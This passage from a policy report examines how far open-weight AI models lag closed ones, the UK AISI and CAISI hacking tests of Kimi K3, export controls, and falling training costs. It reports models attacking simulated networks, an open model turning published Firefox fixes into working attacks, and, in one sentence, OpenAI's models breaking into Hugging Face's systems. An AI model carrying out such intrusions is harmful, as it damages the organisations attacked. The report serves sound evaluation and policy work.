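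Publication also makes mistakes in testing harder to correct. Suppose testers judge a model safe, but a few months later somebody finds a way to get much better results from it, which makes it dangerous. The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, which those who want the dangerous ability have no reason to do.

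### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. One set of tests had 70 separate tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that would usually need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

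AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. On a network called "The Last Ones", a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

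The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the real computing costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could afford about 45 attempts at a task with V4-Pro for each one with Opus 4.5, which would make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness.

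Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines the results of many tests. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. If Epoch AI had instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

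Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on this index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

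Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is based on the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long the same tasks take people. It found a lag of about 4.4 months. According to its figures, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight ones:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

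*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
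| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 (2 on the day of release) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Various | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret tests | Various | 8–10 |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, and Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on secret tests, perhaps because their developers do more of this tuning. Estimates that rely on public tests therefore probably understate the lag. The estimate of eight to ten months may be the better guide for a government worried about what a model can do in the world, because a real attack involves problems the model has not been tuned on.

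Hacking ability also seems to lag behind general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's models. Those models refuse advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 could have learned general skills from them without learning to hack. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of this kind of training, called distillation, but it remains a guess that this explains the weaker hacking ability.

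The measured lag depends on the date of measurement too. Between releases, an open-weight model falls a day further behind every day, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93. An average over several months, like Epoch AI's, will therefore be longer than a release-day figure. The lag also varies by model. In Raschka's release-day figures, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

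All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have not released to the public, so the true lag is longer. Raschka, for example, counts Ergo's lag from the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, to selected organisations in April, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). If Mythos Preview would have scored as well as Fable 5, counting from April would add about two months to Ergo's lag.

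Whether those extra months are useful depends on who has the unreleased model. Mythos Preview helped organisations with access find flaws in their software. A hospital without access benefited only if someone else fixed the software it runs.

The estimates show no clear trend in the lag. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened since 2025, but Barry's estimate from three months later is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and rose to four months in early 2026. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the lag has stayed at 6 to 18 months, and calls this remarkable because the developers of open models have much smaller budgets.

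### The tests of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together while customers could use it only through Moonshot's service. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights became public.

They first gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asked it to build working attacks. The most serious attacks make the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. On the overall score, which also gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 got 32 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the best American models and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

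On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

An average partly hides the danger of a model that succeeds only occasionally, because somebody with a private copy can keep trying. If every attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success is:

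in 10 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

in 22 attempts: 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

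The comparison may also make closed models look more useful to attackers than they are. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone Anthropic or OpenAI would block, an open-weight model that is six months behind may be the most capable one available.

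The two institutes tested Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. They could warn people about the release, but their governments had no authority over Moonshot, so only China could have prevented it.

### What a few months are worth

Defenders can use the lag to find flaws with the best closed models and repair them before attackers have anything as good. This works only if the repairs reach users. Makers of open-source software often publish a repair in their source code before the update reaches ordinary users, and an attacker can study the change to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

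A six-month lead does not help with this problem, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. The lead is more useful if software companies deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, which they can do without any control over AI. It is less useful for equipment that owners seldom update, such as hospital machines and industrial controls.

Laws move much more slowly. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before the US Congress, would take effect after 18 months. If open models stay less than a year behind closed ones, people will by then be able to download models better than any publicly available today. The rules could still cover the closed models of 2028, but they would come too late to stop models with 2026 abilities from being openly released. If models become dangerous once they reach a certain level of skill, as may be true in biology, a lag of several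 months only delays the danger.

### Scarcity at the moment of release

Defenders of compute governance can reply that somebody has to train an open-weight model before anyone can download it, and few companies can train a strong one. In 2026 the best open-weight models came from a few Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and from Amazon. Each company has offices and staff, and a government that can give it orders. Until a company publishes its model's weights, its government has the same kind of power over it that the US government had over Anthropic in June.

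Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of Kimi K3 and earlier models unacceptable. They also had reasons to like the results, since open-weight models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut American companies' prices.

The shortage of chips gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their model weights. Webster points out that they find it hard to serve many customers while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other people run a model on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore encourage companies to publish weights, which makes controlling chips less useful.

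China may be starting to use its power over model releases. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

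DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) adds that the list includes chip design and large computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. A good general-purpose programming model can do both, so the draft's reach depends heavily on how officials interpret those entries.

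The draft covers putting a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Publishing new weights therefore seems to fall under the draft if the model contains restricted technology, but permission looks easy to get. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television that described the licences for open-source releases as automatic. The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to publish models and license them abroad.

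So far the proposal has not stopped leading developers from publishing. GLM-5.3's weights became available in the same month as the draft. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model to date, on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments. But since 16 October exporters have had to register certain transfers, so officials can see who is about to send what abroad, which they would need to know before they could block a release. Webster thinks hacking attacks on Chinese interests could well turn Beijing against open release, though this has not happened yet.

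### American rules on published weights

American export law treats the two kinds of access in almost the opposite way. The regulations behind the order to Anthropic generally do not apply to technology its owner has made available to everyone. The worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, since abandoned, would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since keeping those from foreigners would have achieved little.

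In June 2026 Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5 through a website, but on a literal reading of the rules it might not have needed one to publish the weights. China's draft would require a licence for the weights but not for use through a website. That makes more sense if the aim is to keep some control, because a provider can cut off a customer but cannot take back weights that have been downloaded.

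The White House's voluntary process for testing models before release reportedly does not cover open-weight models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would probably have been challenged in court, where opponents could have cited the 1996 ruling that protected encryption source code as speech. That argument is harder to make for weights, which are numbers that no person wrote or can read as text.

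A ban that covered only American companies would also have kept little from attackers. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on the index Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already public, scored 337. Stopping Amazon would have left the most capable downloadable model available and made more people dependent on Chinese models. China could make the same argument if American companies led in open-weight models. Each government can stop its own developers, but neither gains much by acting alone.

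### Running many copies

Anyone who downloads published weights still needs chips to run the model. An attacker with one target needs only a single working copy, but automating the work of a large organisation or attacking thousands of targets at once takes much more computing power. A thousand installations of the size Kimi recommends would contain 64,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would cost about $2.2 billion and draw around 93 megawatts, not counting cooling. A single site drawing that much power would be well above the 10 megawatts at which outsiders can usually detect a data centre.

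Many smaller users rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of buying chips. The host can check who its customers are and look for signs of abuse, much as the developer of a closed model does. Governments therefore keep some influence over large-scale use after publication, but not over small-scale use, which is enough for a serious crime.

### The case for open release

Organisations can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so a hospital or law firm does not have to send confidential records to a supplier. They can also adapt the model to an unusual task, and AISI adds that no provider can later change it or take it away. Because of the June order, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in a single evening over a dispute they had no part in. A downloaded model would have kept working. For a government outside the United States and China, an open-weight model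 may be the only capable system that a foreign company or state cannot switch off.

Open-weight models also hold prices down. Xinhua reported that using Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service cost a third as much as using Fable 5. Companies that dislike a closed developer's terms can switch to an open-weight model, which weakens the concentration of power that makes a few developers both governable and dangerous. Published weights also help outside researchers, because some experiments require access to the inside of a model. AISI warns that publishing dangerous models creates a lasting risk of misuse, but its staff rely on published weights for part of their safety research.

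Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of people commercial developers probably would not have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

Supporters of openness also dispute that restrictions would make people safer. Their best argument is that if attackers can already download a model with a certain ability, stopping another company from publishing a similar one takes nothing away from them, but defenders lose a tool they could inspect and adapt. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off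 millions more.

Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can, The Next Web reports. That seems right for most organisations, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and a hospital usually does not. The argument about one more release also fails when that release sets a new record. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3, no downloadable model had completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests.

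Most of the benefits do not depend on having the newest and strongest model. A rule that delayed publication of only the few most capable models, until software companies had released their fixes, would not affect the broadcaster in New Zealand or the farmers in East Africa. Moonshot and Amazon would lose something, because part of their models' appeal is being nearly as good as the latest closed ones. China and the United States would both have to apply the rule, or developers in one country would publish what those in the other were holding back.

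## How falling costs spread a capability

Even if both countries applied such a rule, and nobody published the weights of a dangerous model, other developers could eventually train their own. Reaching a given level of capability takes less computation every year, so a group that cannot afford to train a model as capable as today's best may be able to in a few years. Keeping weights private can therefore contain a capability only temporarily.

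### Two prices that move in opposite directions

Each year's best model costs more to train than the previous year's. According to press figures that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Its total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year.

Once somebody has reached a capability, it gets cheaper for others to reach. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months later. The smaller model took roughly a tenth as much computation to train and did better on tests, according to Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. This falling cost bears on premise 5, that dangerous capabilities stay in few hands for long enough. Premise 1, that frontier AI needs scarce inputs, is about the rising cost of reaching the frontier.

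If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

Here C₀ is the amount needed today. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need a hundredth as much, 10²⁴, once gᵗ equals 100:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln g

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ takes 4.2 years if g is 3 and 1.1 years if g is 60. The table also gives the cost of one training run at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

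| Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 10 | Wait if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²³ | $140,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and a cluster that small would be hard to detect from outside. A run of that size would also be well below the European compute threshold. A newcomer would have to pay for staff, data and failed runs too, which would bring the total to several times the cost of one run.

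### Better methods, cheaper chips and other developers' models

Three things make a fixed capability cheaper. The first is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed. Researchers usually count better training data as part of this progress, and data may account for most of it. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily and add text that other models have written for training.

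The price of chips for a given amount of computing also falls by about 30 per cent a year, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites. With g at 3, the price of a capability would then fall by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3, each year, and a hundredfold fall would take 3.2 years instead of 4.2. But the 30 per cent figure is a long-run average, and the cost of renting chips rose in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply.

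The price of running models has fallen even faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that running a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, became 280 times cheaper in under two years. Running somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one, although people sometimes quote such figures as evidence that anyone will soon be able to build frontier AI.

The third cause is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. The 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train the teacher, so distillation lowers the cost of a capability only after somebody has paid the full cost of training a model that has it.

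### Estimates of g

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares the main estimates. Most come from one of two methods. In the simpler one, researchers find the least training compute that any model has used to reach a given level of capability, and measure how fast that minimum falls over time. Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. In the other, researchers assume an equation that relates a model's capability to its compute and release date, and fit it to data on many models. Ho and several colleagues used this method in 2024 and 2025, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used it in 2025.

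| Estimate | Method | Central value of g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Equation | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation | 6 | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute over time | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted mean) | 2–30,000 across capability levels |
| Scher's overall view | Judgement | 20 | 2–200 |
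| Ho's overall view, 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while Scher's covers every way of getting a better model from the same training compute, including distillation. Scher also separates catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed for an existing capability falls, from progress at the frontier, which is the extent to which better methods help the leaders reach something new. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers can learn from the leaders' models and know that the goal is achievable. Premise 5 is about catch-up, so governments should give the higher estimates more weight here than in a forecast of the frontier.

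The data are also very noisy. From the same models, Scher got a median fall of 16-fold a year across capability levels and a mean of 60-fold. At one level the fall was 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that level was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. The difference arose because xAI had used an inefficient method, not because anyone had made training ten times more efficient in that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B caused the high result. When Scher removed both, the mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure.

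Developers tune newer models for benchmarks, which probably pushes the estimates up. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to running the model.

Experiments have found much smaller gains than the 2024 estimate, according to which better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. After adding gains reported in other papers, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. They attribute much of the rest to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, for example, matched an older design with 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*,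 a separate analysis by Gundlach that held the amount of data and the size of the model fixed, put algorithmic progress at only about 1.6-fold a year.

If this is right, small developers benefit less from new methods than large ones, and the cost of a capability may fall more slowly once it is already low. The formula for C(t) leaves out this effect because it uses the same g at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP in their experiments and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger, so their results may not hold at the sizes that matter here.

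Ho calls the evidence shoddy and admits that his own figure of 10 might change from day to day. Ten is still a sensible middle value for planning, since it lies between the estimates for pre-training alone and Scher's. A government that assumes 3 because it is the best-known figure will probably overestimate how much time it has.

All of these estimates are based on models released by the end of 2025, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If they find better methods faster than people did, g will rise. In February 2026, Ho expected a shortage of computing power to limit this rise, because researchers have to test new methods in large experiments. OpenAI's agents then doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October.

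### How far behind a poorer developer should be

Researchers use the term effective compute for the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and that a follower uses equally good methods but always has only 1/R of the leader's compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, when Gᴸ = R:

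L = ln R ÷ ln G

If the leader has ten times as much compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the follower is one year behind.

The formula also works in reverse. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026. With G at 10, a lag of a third of a year implies:

R = 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2

The real differences in compute are larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while OpenAI's o1 may have taken ten times as much. Yet R1 was only about 130 days behind o1 on Raschka's measure. Ordinary progress alone could close a tenfold gap in that time only if effective compute grew about 640-fold a year (10^(365 ÷ 130)).

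Part of the difference may come from setting G too low. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve tenfold a year, G is 50, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be seven months behind. But a four-month lag would still imply that the leader had only 3.7 times as much compute. The rest of the difference is probably due partly to help from the leaders' models and ideas, partly to unusually good researchers among the followers, and partly to tests that make the followers look closer than they are.

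When R1 came out in January 2025, people were most struck by its low reported cost. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 builds on, cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That estimate left out experiments, staff and the purchase of chips, so the many comparisons with American companies' total spending were misleading. The estimate is also nearly two years old, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model released 13 months after V3, would have cost about $8 million to train at the same rate.

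### What copying and distillation can do

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Such a developer could try to invent better methods than the leaders use, copy the leaders' methods, or distil their models.

Developers with fewer chips are unlikely to catch up with the leaders through better methods alone. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to use them efficiently, and DeepSeek has devised several methods that other developers admire. But the leaders can run many more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for local prices.

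Copying a new capability can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although its developers had published limited information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But followers still have to do their own training runs, which may take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy whatever the followers publish.

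Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also needs little data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. However, smaller students lose more of their teacher's ability. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 71.5 per cent on a set of very hard science questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. DeepSeek's distilled versions scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters, 49.1 per cent with 7 billion, and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion.

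Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but does not eliminate it. The savings can be far larger for one narrow skill, which is less reassuring because someone planning an attack may need only one. Anthropic goes further, claiming that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by distilling their models on a large scale and exploiting loopholes in the export controls. But Anthropic sells such models and has an obvious interest in restricting its competitors. Epoch AI's analysis supports the weaker claim that distillation is one of several reasons Chinese developers have stayed close.

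Distillation is the one cause of falling costs that governments could slow through a few large developers. To distil a closed model, a company needs to ask it a great many questions, and the developer can limit accounts, check who its customers are or keep its best model for selected partners. Governments have no similar way to stop researchers from finding better methods or chipmakers from improving their chips. But a developer loses revenue when it refuses customers, and it cannot control who distils a model once the weights are public.

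### Frontier ability on a gaming computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that anyone with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures based on test questions, and 12 months when people compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

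The main limit is the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes after compression. For a model with 40 billion parameters, the largest that fits:

40 × 10⁹ × 0.54 bytes ≈ 21.6 gigabytes for the weights

The text the model is working on takes about another 7 gigabytes, and other software takes about 2. One model within the limit, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on the same hard science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier.

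The real lag was probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The calculation also allows for only 8,000 tokens of text, about the length of a long magazine article. An autonomous system that works for hours has to keep track of far more, so a model on a home computer could match frontier models at answering questions and still be much worse at carrying out a long attack.

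By late October 2026, Epoch AI had not listed a newer estimate of the lag for consumer hardware. The strongest open-weight models have grown far too large to fit on one graphics card. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of an RTX 5090. Developers still publish small models, but the 2025 lag may not apply to the long tasks that matter most now.

Training is becoming easier to disperse as well, since researchers are finding ways to spread one run over many sites.

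### Whether the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level for the same money.

If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today and its price falls tenfold a year, a developer with $1 billion can have it now, one with $100 million can have it after a year, and one with $10 million can have it after two. By then, the first developer can spend its $1 billion on a better model that would have cost $100 billion at today's prices.

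Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments should therefore make sure that those developers test their models and share what they find, and should prepare defences before everyone else catches up. This gives premise 5 a more limited form, in which the few large developers can warn of a dangerous capability but cannot contain it permanently.

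*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each further increase in compute improves a model less, so developers with small budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the best, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially faster.

A simplified version of their argument uses the error that a language model makes when predicting text. Some of that error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Call the avoidable part e. The leader's advantage is:

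e(follower) − e(leader)

The leader's avoidable error cannot be less than zero, so its advantage over the follower cannot exceed the follower's avoidable error, e(follower). As methods and chips improve, e(follower) shrinks towards zero even on a fixed budget, so the leader's advantage must shrink towards zero too.

How long this takes depends on the scaling law. If avoidable error is proportional to C^−0.05, with the exponent taken from the 2020 study mentioned earlier, the follower needs a million times more effective compute to halve it, which takes six years at tenfold growth a year. If error is proportional to C^−0.15, the follower needs only about a hundred times more, which takes two years.

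A small difference in prediction error can also correspond to a large difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue from benchmark results that prediction error does track important capabilities. But benchmark scores are bound to converge eventually because they have a maximum, while the length of the tasks that models can finish does not. If one model can finish tasks 1.7 times as long as another can, the difference is 7 hours when the weaker model can finish 10-hour tasks and 70 hours when it can finish 100-hour tasks.

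*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to the computation used in running models and focuses on the choice of measure. It finds sharply diminishing returns when a model spends more computation on a single task. But a company or country can also use extra chips to do more tasks. Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, and the benefit of that need not diminish. So the richer one could keep a large advantage in the amount of work its systems do even after everyone's models had become about equally clever.

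So far the measured lag between open-weight and closed models has not clearly shrunk, which favours Pilz, Heim and Brown. Gundlach and colleagues could reply that their prediction is about the long run. Both groups expect any particular dangerous capability to spread, but they disagree about whether somebody will still be ahead when it does.

### Fixed dangers and races

How much this disagreement matters depends on whether a danger comes from absolute or relative capability, a distinction that Heim, Anderljung and Belfield drew. If a danger begins at a fixed level of skill, a government should care about the cost C(t), because the danger arrives when an attacker can afford to reach that level. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could help an amateur make a pathogen, groups with $1.4 million to spend on a training run could make such a model in one to four years, however far ahead OpenAI or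 Google was by then.

If danger comes from being ahead, the lag L matters more. Better planning systems give an army an advantage only until its rival has equally good ones. A lead protects people only if those who hold it can do something useful before others catch up. Defenders can patch a browser in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

Hacking has some features of both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released Fable 5. That is mildly encouraging evidence that defences are holding up, but three months is a short time, and a poll of the public would probably miss attacks on companies or governments. Fable 5 also has safeguards that a downloaded model would lack.

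### Restrain, prepare or adapt

Because costs are falling, Barnett wants to stop training before anyone reaches a catastrophically dangerous level. He counts a model as that dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help build a dangerous successor, or be modified to cause harm. He wants to act before training because nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy of a finished model is gone. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and someone could carry one out of the building on a hard drive.

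Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. But the limit would have to fall as methods improved. If g were 3, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ in about two years. If g were 60, it would have to drop that far in seven months. Barnett accepts that governments would probably have to restrict AI research as well to hold development back for more than a few months, perhaps by regularly interviewing researchers about their work. He also concedes that the approach would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

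This is the only one of the three approaches that could prevent a danger for which no defence exists, but it is also by far the most demanding. China and the United States would have to accept inspections and limits on research before anyone had seen the disaster they were trying to avoid. Because nobody knows where the dangerous level is, they might also give up years of benefits unnecessarily. They also could not wait for the best equipment, chips with built-in meters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* implies that these chips will take at least five and a half years to develop and spread. Even with g at 3, a given capability would by then need about 400 times less compute.

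Barnett separates the ban from steps that would keep it possible, such as recording where chips are and requiring developers to report what their models can do. Those steps cost much less, and a government could justify them without sharing his view of the danger.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a less restrictive approach in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She argued that trying to keep a capability from everyone else indefinitely would fail and could require very intrusive controls. But there is usually a delay between the first developer reaching a capability and many people having it. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare.

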